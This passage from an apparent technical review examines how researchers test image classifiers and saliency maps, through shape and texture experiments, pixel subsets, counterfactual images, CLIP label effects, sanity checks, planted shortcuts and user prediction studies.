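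| Edit | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | ConvNeXtV2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 80% | | | |
| Overall shape disrupted | 83% | | | |
| Parts disrupted | 28% | 62% | 65% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older network depends mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel, and not on texture. But by their own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling on the six-by-six grid left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore come from shuffling being the stronger edit. Shuffling also adds straight seams that photographs don't normally contain.

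Both results can be true, because Geirhos's images show which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, whereas Burgert's show how well it classifies images when one cue is weak. A network could follow texture in a conflict and still correctly classify most ordinary photographs by shape after the texture was removed.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement benchmark of 6,000 images that present one cue at a time. Ten of its categories are recognisable mainly by shape, such as "hourglass", and ten by texture, such as "brain coral". The score uses the correct label's place $r_i$ in the full ranked list:

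$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label in second place contributes 1/2 and one in hundredth place contributes 1/100, whereas both would count as zero under accuracy. By this measure, a ResNet-50 is almost equally sensitive to shape and texture, with texture accounting for 0.49 of the combined sensitivity, compared with 0.77 on the older benchmark. Because the shape images and texture images show different categories, the new score also depends on how well each network recognizes those categories.

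Newer models score higher on the original test. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, measured a shape bias of 0.60 for a large CLIP-type model. The score rose steadily as they blurred the pictures more, because blurring removes fine texture. They think the same effect explains most of the 0.99 that other researchers had reported for Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify pictures, because its preprocessing shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels.

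*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8% for multimodal language models when they chose from a list of options. Those models, which include GPT-4V and the first Gemini, are several generations old.

### Small sets of pixels that are enough

The experiments so far remove or replace a feature that people can name. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, let an algorithm decide what to remove. The algorithm looks for a sufficient input subset, which is a minimal set of pixels that keeps a label's probability above a threshold when the experimenter replaces all the others with an average value. At each step it removes the pixel whose absence lowers the confidence least, so the most important pixels go last. For larger images,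 it uses gradients to remove many pixels at a time.

A small ResNet classified 92.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, both when it was given the full 32 by 32 pixel images and when it was given only a selected 5% of the pixels, about 51 scattered dots per image. Its confidence was on average 3.5 points higher for the dots. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, its accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance. Four people who saw the selected dots got 19.2% right.

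On average, the network Inception v3 needed 9% of an ImageNet picture to reach 90% confidence. Many of the selected pixels lay near the picture's border, outside the object. For a pizza, they outlined the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light they were all sky.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a label where people see nothing meaningful. They argue that the dots are real statistical patterns in the data, because networks trained only on dot patterns classified test images' dot patterns about as accurately as ordinary networks classify full photographs.

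That argument has a gap because the algorithm used the first network's predicted label to choose the dots for each test image, so the positions of the dots may reveal the label to the new network. Random dots don't test for this, because their positions carry no information about the label.

The part of an image that is enough to keep the score high may not be what the network normally uses. The algorithm searches an enormous number of subsets to find one that works, much as Nguyen and colleagues searched for their fooling images, and a mostly blank picture is unlike anything in the training data. When the whole pizza is visible, the network may rely on the cheese. Covering only the plate would test that.

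The dot patterns also transfer poorly between networks. One ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of its own patterns correctly, but a second ResNet-18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Two networks can therefore give nearly the same labels for ordinary photographs while relying on different pixels. When Carter and colleagues averaged the logits of several networks, the combined classifier needed larger subsets of pixels. Subsets were smaller for images that a network misclassified than for those it classified correctly, even though the network was less confident about the misclassified images.

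### Several regions that each suffice

More than one small region of a picture may be enough to sustain a classifier's confidence. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. For 80% of the photographs, the network VGG needed no more than ten patches, about a fifth of the picture. The ten patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest were enough for only about half the photographs.

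In a picture of a goldfinch, the search found three regions that each produced a confident "goldfinch". It is unclear how common this is. Shitole and colleagues report an average of nearly two completely separate regions per photograph, but in their breakdown 79% of the photographs have only one, which would put the average at about 1.2.

Covering one region at a time can mislead when either of two regions is enough for the classification. Suppose a network gives "goldfinch" a score of 0.95 whenever the bird's head or wing is visible. Covering only one of them leaves the score at 0.95, so an occlusion map shows neither as important. The score drops only when both are covered, which reveals that the network depends on them.

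The structured attention graph displays these combinations. Its top level shows up to three sufficient regions that overlap as little as possible. Each region sits above versions of it with one more patch removed, and every version is labeled with the network's confidence. A steep drop in confidence between two versions marks a patch that matters when only the rest of that region is visible. The display consists only of edited images and their scores, so it needs no gradients, although the search uses a saliency map to decide which patches to try first.

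Shitole's team tested the graph on 60 students. Each student answered ten questions about which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would get the higher confidence. Students who had the graph averaged 8.6 correct answers, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5.4 for another saliency method. Guessing would give 5. The graph had an advantage because it contained the network's scores for covered versions of the same photograph, and students could click to highlight the ones that overlapped with each answer. The study shows that people can use scores for edited images to predict the effect of similar edits, but it didn't test whether they could predict the network's answer for a different bird.

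### Generated counterfactual images

Cutting, covering and shuffling visibly damage an image, but image generators can make an edited picture that looks like an ordinary photograph. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) edits attributes such as a person's fringe or make-up, one at a time and together, and records how an age or gender classifier's score changes. Editing attributes together matters for the same reason as covering both the bird's head and its wing.

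The approach is most useful where suitable photographs are scarce. A hospital may X-ray its sickest patients from a different direction than other patients, so a classifier could learn to use the direction as a shortcut for detecting the disease. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes ten classifiers trained to detect fluid around the lungs, each on data with a stronger correlation between direction and fluid than the last. For each X-ray, a generator produced an image of the same chest from the other direction. The share of predictions that changed between the two images rose from 11% for the classifier trained without the shortcut to 47% for the one trained with the strongest shortcut.

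This barely affected performance on real images. All ten classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.84 on a standard measure of how well they rank patients with fluid above patients without it. A classifier with no reason to use the direction still changed its answer for 11% of the generated images, perhaps because the generator altered something else, so only the increase above 11% is good evidence of the shortcut.

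Image generators often change more than the experimenter requests. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) found that edits made by text instruction frequently altered unrelated attributes or much of the background. Correlations in the training data make the problem worse. If most of the wolves in a generator's training images are in snow, a request to remove the snow may also make the animal look more like a husky. A fall in the "wolf" score could then come from the missing snow or from the change to the animal.

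Some methods use the classifier to guide the generator, which changes the picture step by step until the score for a label rises. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) objects that these methods assume the score can rise without any change to other medically relevant features, which is false when the features occur together in patients. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) adds that the resulting picture may reflect the generator's biases as well as the classifier, and that a realistic picture can hide the evidence the classifier responded to.

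An experimenter can check an edit by measuring what else it changed. *CASL* (2026) uses a classifier for each attribute and divides the change in the intended attribute's logit by the average change in the logits of all the others. If the logit for "snow" falls by 4 and the logits for other attributes change by 0.5 on average, the ratio is 8. This check covers only attributes that have a classifier. A control edit made with the same generator covers more. For example, replacing the snow with different snow would show how much the generator's other changes affect the "wolf" score.

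### Changing the labels

The experimenter can also keep the image fixed and change the labels. This is easy with a vision-language classifier such as CLIP, because its labels are ordinary text. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each label. The classifier computes the cosine similarity between the image's list and each label's, divides the similarities by a temperature, and applies a softmax. The similarities are close together, so the temperature has to be small for the probabilities to differ much. The invented examples below all use the same image and a temperature of 0.01.

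| Labels | Similarities | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| "cello", "violin" | 0.28, 0.26 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| "cello", "violin" in a different wording | 0.28, 0.29 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| "cello", "violin", "cellist" | 0.28, 0.26, 0.30 | 0.12, 0.02, 0.87 |

A change of 0.03 in one similarity reverses the ranking, so the phrasing of a label can determine which label ranks first. Researchers reduce this dependence by averaging over many phrasings, and Wolff and colleagues used the standard set of 80. The effect of which other labels are on the list is harder to remove by averaging. Adding "cellist" to the list moves "cello" from first place to second.

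In CLIP, as in any model that applies a softmax to separately scored labels, adding a label doesn't change the ratios between the other labels' probabilities. This need not hold for multimodal language models, because they read the instruction and all the options together. Gavrikov and colleagues varied one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording of the prompt, for example by telling it to identify the main shape. These changes had little effect on how often the model named one of the two correct categories.

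### Written labels in the picture

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) showed CLIP a Granny Smith apple, and it gave the label "Granny Smith" a probability of 85.6%. After they stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP gave "iPod" 99.7% and "Granny Smith" 0.1%. They linked the mistake to units in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

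The ranked list for the second picture doesn't show that the answer came from handwriting. Removing the note does, and replacing it with a blank note or one with an unrelated word would show whether the paper itself has an effect. A saliency map that highlighted the note would suggest which experiment to run, but it wouldn't show whether the network was responding to the word.

The list gave CLIP few suitable labels. CLIP learned from captions that often repeat words that appear in the picture, so "iPod" is a reasonable match for the note, even though it is a poor name for the fruit. Adding the label "an apple with a note that says iPod" would test whether CLIP had also recognised the apple. If that label ranked first, the original result would reflect the limited options more than what CLIP can detect.

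Later models are still vulnerable to misleading text in images. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading words beside them, along with versions with the words removed. Comparing the two separates the effect of the text from the difficulty of the photograph. The words substantially reduced the accuracy of the vision-language models they tested. Large multimodal models also made such mistakes, particularly when their image network was itself easy to mislead, but those with larger language models were less affected.

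### Ranked descriptions

Because the labels can be any text, a researcher can try to make the classifier's reasons part of the list. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 which visual features help to identify each category. For "hen", the answers included a beak, feathers and a comb. They then had CLIP score the picture against phrases such as "hen, which has a beak", and averaged the results. If $D(c)$ is the set of descriptions for category $c$, the category's score is

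$$s(c, x) = \frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d \in D(c)} \phi(d, x)$$

where $\phi(d,x)$ measures how well description $d$ matches image $x$. The method was a few points more accurate on ImageNet than the category names alone. Menon and Vondrick also presented the descriptions as explanations, since a user can see which ones scored highest and edit those that cause mistakes.

The explanation is exact in the sense that each description contributes a known share of the score. But each share belongs to a whole phrase that includes the category's name, so "Hen, which has a beak" may score highly because of "hen", even if the beak is out of view.

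Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested whether the meaning of the descriptions matters. Their method, WaffleCLIP, replaces the descriptions with random words or strings of characters. A label might read "hen, which has" followed by gibberish. The gains across many classification tasks were comparable to those from GPT-3's descriptions. Averaging over many versions of a label seems to help regardless of what the added text means, just as averaging over 80 phrasings does.

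This means that improved accuracy doesn't prove the descriptions are informative, so it can't justify reading the top ones as reasons. CLIP may still use them, however. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, designed a test that excludes the benefit of averaging over altered names. They then selected descriptions that distinguish a category from the ones CLIP is most likely to confuse with it, and these improved accuracy on seven datasets. Some descriptions therefore contribute through their meaning, but an arbitrary list from a language model may contain few that do.

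Random words provide a useful control for a single picture. If "hen, which has a beak" has a similarity of 0.300 and "hen" with random words averages 0.297, mentioning the beak adds at most 0.003, and the name supplies nearly all the rest. Even a larger difference would show only that the phrase fits the picture better, perhaps because hens in general have beaks. To find out whether CLIP responds to this hen's beak, the experimenter has to cover the beak, score the same phrases again, and compare the change with the change from covering an equally large patch of feathers.

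## Tests of saliency maps on models whose behaviour is known

Covering the hen's beak tests a suspicion about one part of the picture. A saliency map scores every part at once, but only for a single label, which someone has to choose before making the map.

### Choosing the label

People usually map the top-ranked label, so the classifier's output determines what the map explains. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, always maps the predicted label, but *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) maps the correct label if its probability is above 0.05, and the top label otherwise. If the dataset labelled the cello photograph "acoustic guitar", which scored 0.081, the first paper would map "cello" and the second would map "acoustic guitar".

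These two maps would look different, because the cello and the guitar are separate objects in different parts of the picture. A map shows where the evidence for a label lies, so two competing labels for the same object can have nearly the same map. Xie and colleagues found that the Grad-CAM maps for "screwdriver" and "syringe" were almost identical when both labels were for the same tool, and they argue that nobody could match the two maps to the two labels.

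Comparing maps can therefore help an engineer decide whether a runner-up label names a second object, but it isn't reliable. For a photograph of a computer keyboard and a mouse, the maps for the two labels were also very similar. Xie's team considered grouping labels by how much their maps overlap, but struggled to find a threshold that suited every case.

### Grouping confused labels

They grouped the labels by the classifier's scores instead. The method has five steps:

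1. Run the classifier on the training images and treat each image's top labels as the words of a short document.
2. Apply a statistical method for finding topics in text, which arranges the labels in a tree so that labels that often appear in the same documents sit on the same branch.
3. For a new image, take the top labels, either a fixed number such as five or as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to more than 0.95. Split them into groups according to the lowest branches of the tree.
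4. Make a map for each group, subtract the map for all the other groups, and keep only the positive values.
5. Within each group, subtract from each label's map the map for the rest of the group, and keep only the positive values inside the area found in step 4.

For the top five labels of the cello photograph, step 3 groups "cello" with "violin" and the two guitar labels with "banjo". Step 4 separates the two sides of the picture. In step 5, the bottom of the instrument's body favours "cello" over "violin", while the middle of the strings favours "violin".

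To measure the gain, the researchers deleted pixels in the order given by each map and tracked the probability of the label multiplied by one minus the probability of its rivals. This product should fall quickly if the map highlights the pixels that distinguish the label from its rivals. Over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the average area under the curve for ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM was 0.00754 for ordinary maps and 0.00578 for the grouped ones, a reduction of 23%. Subtracting all the other top labels at once, without groups, reduced it by only 5%. Some gain was to be expected, because the measure depends on contrast between labels, which ordinary maps aren't designed to show.

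The grouped maps were also easier to tell apart. Postgraduate students on a machine-learning course matched pairs of maps to pairs of confused labels correctly 45% of the time with ordinary maps and 83% with grouped ones. First-year students without that training scored 40% and 75%. Guessing would give 50%, so both groups did no better than chance with the ordinary maps.

### Maps of probabilities and maps of logits

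A map of a label's logit and a map of its probability can differ for the same region. In the invented example below, an engineer covers one region of a photograph at a time and reruns a two-label classifier.

| Covered region | "Cello" logit | "Guitar" logit | "Cello" probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Musicians' hands | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Guitar | 5 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Cello | 2 | 4 | 0.12 |

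Covering the hands lowers the "cello" and "guitar" logits by 2 each, so a map of the "cello" logit marks the hands as important, while a map of the "cello" probability leaves them blank. The guitar has no effect on the "cello" logit, but the probability map shows it as strong evidence against "cello". Both maps are correct, so a reader has to know which score the software used.

### Deletion and insertion tests

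The deletion test removes pixels in the order a saliency map ranks them, most important first, and grades the map by the label's average probability during the process. A lower average is better. Suppose a bird photograph has four patches, and the classifier gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.90. If a map ranks the patches head, wing, branch, sky, the probabilities before each deletion might be 0.90, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, which average 0.36. A map with the opposite ranking might produce 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, which average 0.81, so it gets a worse grade than the first map.

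The insertion test adds patches to an empty picture in the same order, and here a higher average is better. With these numbers, the map that ranks the head first scores 0.81, and the map that ranks the sky first scores 0.36. Both tests use the map only to choose the edits, and compute its score entirely from the classifier's outputs for the edited images.

A map's grade also depends on how the test treats negative evidence. In the cello example, covering the guitar raises the probability of "cello" from 0.73 to 0.98. A test that ranks pixels by the size of their attribution, ignoring its sign, would delete the guitar early and penalise a map that had correctly marked it as evidence against "cello". *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* found that its method's advantage over others narrowed when the evaluation discarded signs.

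A more serious objection is that greyed-out pictures don't look like real photographs, so the label's probability may fall even if the deleted pixels contained no evidence for it.

Hooker and colleagues proposed the best-known reply, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The experimenter replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with grey, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new network has trained on images with grey pixels, a drop is better evidence that the removed pixels contained useful information than it would be without retraining.

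However, ROAR tests what a new network can learn, which may differ from what the original network used. The invented classifier recognises wolves only by the snow, in a collection where every wolf stands in snow, so a faithful map would mark the snow. If the experimenter deletes the snow from every image and retrains, the new network can learn to recognise the animals and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would score the faithful map poorly. The new network may also infer the label from the positions of the deleted pixels, as may have happened in Carter and colleagues' experiment with scattered dots.

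Many researchers also check whether a map falls on the labelled object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* scores 13 attribution methods on eight networks with 1,000 photographs, and one of its measures compares the maps with outlines of the objects. However, if a classifier relies on the background, a faithful map should fall outside the outline.

Even when a network does use the object, different maps can score best on the two kinds of grade. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) compared its own maps with Grad-CAM and two related methods on photographs of birds and pets. Its maps scored best in every deletion and insertion comparison, but maps from Score-CAM, one of the older methods, overlapped best with the animals' outlines. The paper suggests that a network may need only a few distinctive parts of an animal. A map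 of those parts scores well when the experimenter deletes them, but poorly when it is compared with the outline of the whole animal.

### Random weights and random labels

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the image, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals.

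Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU unit, produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. Both methods' maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier.

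When integrated gradients and gradient times input were tested on Inception v3, the shape of a small bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the signs of the maps' values were scrambled almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the picture shows up in the map whatever the network has learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this explanation. It found that integrated gradients and several similar methods did respond to random weights once the multiplication was removed.

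In a second experiment, Adebayo's team trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of those labels. These networks were no more accurate than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, the guided backpropagation map still assigned positive importance to most of the digit, and someone who saw only the map could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

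Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the results of these checks depend on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so the correct map marks the digit, and a random network's map may well mark it too. If it does, the two maps match even if the saliency method works.

They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from the one a random network would produce. In one, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation marked both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for a trained one. In pictures that combined a digit with a shape, it also marked whichever one the network had learned to name.

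These experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but for ordinary photographs with one central object, its maps looked the same when the weights were random. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too easy to pass to distinguish between methods. Passing is weak evidence anyway, since a method that converted the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticises the version of the test that randomises weights starting at the output layer.

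Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomised the layers of its own network and reported little similarity between the new maps and the originals.

### Planted shortcuts

A stricter test needs a network whose reason for an answer is known. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created such networks by adding shortcuts to the training images. One task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. They added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one group, "pre-puberty". They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

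The researchers used only the network's outputs to confirm that it relied on the shortcut. They took images that the network had placed in other groups, added the tag, and counted how often the answer changed to "pre-puberty". They classed a network as relying on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as clean if its answers switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and every group.

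The researchers then scored how similar the networks' maps were to an ideal map that marked only the shortcut. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, and scores of 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity. They tested gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients for noisy copies of an image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

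| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relying on the tag, tagged X-rays: similarity to ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network, tagged X-rays: similarity to the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Network relying on the blur, blurred X-rays: similarity to ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
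| Network relying on the tag against clean network, X-rays without tags | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also partly marked it when the network ignored it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that the network relied on it when it did not. The maps did much worse with the blur, but the size of this failure is uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix lists similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

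The last row represents an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. The two networks' maps were much alike for guided backpropagation. They differed considerably for the other three methods, but the difference would be little use to her without a clean network for comparison. The maps also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. To find the shortcut, she would have to choose a tagged X-ray and ask for the map of "pre-puberty", and she would have little reason to do both unless she already suspected the tag.

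Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps contain more information than these similarity scores suggest. In a simulation, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, so the scores can be hard to interpret. They instead trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without it, then trained another classifier to tell from a single integrated-gradients map which kind of network had produced it. On unseen networks, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for flat shapes and at least 98% of the time for pictures of three-dimensional shapes. For the three-dimensional shapes, it did almost as well on pictures of unaffected classes without the shortcut, in which people could see no sign of a problem.

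Reliance on a shortcut therefore leaves traces across a network's maps. But the detector learned from 140 networks, half of which relied on the same shortcut it later had to find. An engineer who could train such a set would already know which shortcut to look for. The toy pictures were also much simpler than X-rays.

In 2019, researchers used LRP to show that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark, which became a standard example of a saliency map exposing a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. One version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, another had it on half of each, and the third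 had none.

The networks trained on the uneven version used the watermark. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.92 on pictures like those they had trained on, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Yet their maps hardly differed from those of the other networks. With all five attribution methods, pixels in the watermarked area got roughly twice the average importance, whichever photographs the network had trained on. Whether a picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Among the networks trained with watermarks, whether the watermark predicted the label explained only 2% to 3%.

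The maps gave watermarks the most importance in the networks trained without them. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may respond to them because it has to discount them to classify the animal underneath, but this can't explain the result for networks trained without any. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow conspicuous features of the picture, such as bright areas and sharp edges. When they reversed the colour encoding so that bright pixels had low values, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more, although the pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate.

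The study left out Grad-CAM and the signs of the attributions. The signs changed fastest in the random-weight experiments, so signed maps of one label might distinguish the networks better.

### Mosaics

Another way to know roughly where the evidence lies is to combine several photographs. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, build mosaics of four photographs, two showing the target label and two showing other labels. The main score is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the two photographs showing the target label. A map that spread its attribution evenly would score 0.5.

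The test is more complete if it also counts negative attributions, which should fall on the other two photographs. The same map can then be used to calculate all the usual measures of a classifier's errors, such as the share of negative attribution that falls in the wrong place.

The answer key is only approximate. One of their mosaics, for example, combines Bernese mountain dogs with Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which look so similar that part of one dog could be real evidence for the other breed. Fresz and colleagues describe a design by Rao and colleagues that removes this doubt by giving the network a separate output for each photograph, with no connection to the other three. Any attribution outside the right photograph is then a mistake. But a map could pass this test by highlighting the right photograph, even if it highlights the wrong part of the dog.

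### Location and what it leaves out

A saliency map can show a location within one picture, such as a known tag on an X-ray or a cello beside a guitar, which a list of scores can't. It can therefore suggest which region to cover first, before anyone edits the image. The tests with planted shortcuts suggest that such a location is worth testing but isn't enough to show that a network relies on a shortcut.

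A clean map is even weaker evidence if someone has a reason to hide a shortcut. Several research groups have shown that people can manipulate maps. Srinivas and Fleuret, for example, showed that adding the same function of the image to every logit can change the map without changing any of the output probabilities. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept a clean map as proof that a network is sound.

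In another experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures in a collection and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures scored 0.97 on similar ones but 0.64 when brightness was no longer correlated with the label. A heatmap can't locate this shortcut because brightness, like contrast or an overall colour tint, is a property of the whole picture. The researchers therefore calculated the share of attribution that went to lightness rather than to hue and saturation. For four of the five methods, this share rose and fell with the brightness of the test picture, even when there was no reason for the network to use brightness.

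Maps also tend to miss evidence that comes from the absence of a feature. For the networks trained on uneven watermarks, a picture without a watermark was more likely to be a cat, so the empty corner was informative. Yet the maps gave that corner only about average importance.

A heatmap also doesn't usually show the size of an effect. Software stretches each map to fill the same range of colours, so contributions of 4 and 2 look the same as contributions of 0.04 and 0.02. Adebayo and colleagues point out that integrated gradients' attributions add up to the output score, but that the picture doesn't usually show this. Measuring the effect means changing the image and running the classifier again. The researchers who planted the hospital tag did this and found that it could move more than 85% of the other X-rays into the "pre-puberty" group.

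## Experiments with people: predicting the model and finding its biases

A heatmap or a list of scores describes one image the classifier has already labelled, but an engineer usually wants to know how it will label others. Researchers test how much people learn from these displays by asking them to predict the classifier's output for a new image, to say which attributes of an image affect the output, or to decide whether a model is good enough to use. A display that helps with one task may not help with the others.

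### Predicting detections of cats and horses

Alqaraawi and colleagues ran their forward-prediction test on 64 people with technical backgrounds, divided into four groups. All four groups saw twelve examples for each of the fourteen new photographs. One group saw them with LRP saliency maps, one with bar charts of the ten highest scores, one with both, and one with neither.

The examples were training images whose internal features resembled those of the new photograph. In six of them the network had correctly detected the animal, in three it had missed the animal, and in three it had detected an animal that wasn't there. The new photographs all had middling scores. In pilot tests, people could hardly predict the output when the score was close to the detection threshold, but predicted it easily when the score was high.

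People who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045, meaning a gap this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the maps had no effect). That is less than one extra correct answer over fourteen photographs. Participants in all four groups were about equally confident in their predictions.

The score charts had no significant effect (p = 0.169), but the results don't rule out an effect as large as that of the maps. The published statistics imply that the groups with and without charts differed by about 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.8 points, the researchers would have needed about 130 people in each group, but they had 32.

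Guessing at random would give 50%. Always answering "detected" would have given 71%, more than the average with maps, because the network had reported the animal in ten of the fourteen photographs. Participants could have inferred this strategy from the examples, since the network had reported the animal in nine of every twelve. Someone who recognised every animal and assumed that the network did too would have scored only 43%.

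Participants leaned towards the second strategy. They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right for only 42.9% of the photographs. They predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against firm conclusions from this breakdown, because they didn't fully balance the order of the photographs and included none for which the network had correctly reported no animal.

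The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network responded to. With maps, 83.9% of the features they mentioned were ones a map could highlight, such as legs, tail or outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background and colour. The charts made no measurable difference to this either.

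These lists don't show that people with maps understood the network better. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a map may lead people to neglect properties it can't highlight, such as contrast or lighting. The maps for missed animals also showed very little, so they gave few clues about what the network had failed to find. A score chart shows how close a missed horse came to the threshold, but not what would have raised its score.

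### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested forward prediction with 1,150 people recruited online. They used three networks, each with a different pair of labels. The first told wolves from huskies by the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third, a ResNet-50, often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

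Each participant worked on one pair in three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the network's labels and then predicted its labels for seven new ones. Most groups also saw a saliency map of each image they studied, made with one of six methods. A baseline group saw only the images and labels, and a control group saw maps of areas that stand out visually, computed without the network. Nobody saw maps of the new images, because participants might have guessed the label from such a map without learning anything about the network.

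The researchers define the usefulness of a type of map as a ratio:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who trained with the maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who trained without them}}$$

The table shows accuracy averaged over the three rounds.

| Shown with the training images | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Labels and a map unrelated to the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
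| Labels and plain gradient map | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Labels and SmoothGrad map | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Labels and occlusion map | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Labels and Grad-CAM map | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM had a utility of 1.34 for the wolves, and occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No type of map helped with the foxes.

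The network had mislabelled half of the wolf and husky images, so participants couldn't succeed just by recognising the animals. The labels alone gave good evidence of the shortcut, since a wolf on grass labelled "husky" suggests that the network was using the background. Yet people who saw only the labels averaged 62%. A Grad-CAM map that highlighted the snow directed participants to evidence already available in the images and labels.

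Colin and colleagues looked for reasons why the maps failed for the foxes. These maps were about as faithful as those for the other pairs on the deletion test, and they weren't noticeably more complex. But the regions they highlighted for the two foxes looked very similar. Across all three pairs of labels, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions were more alike.

The researchers suggest that the maps failed because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. This is plausible, but it rests on only three pairs of labels, which also differ in other ways.

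### A grid of sorted images

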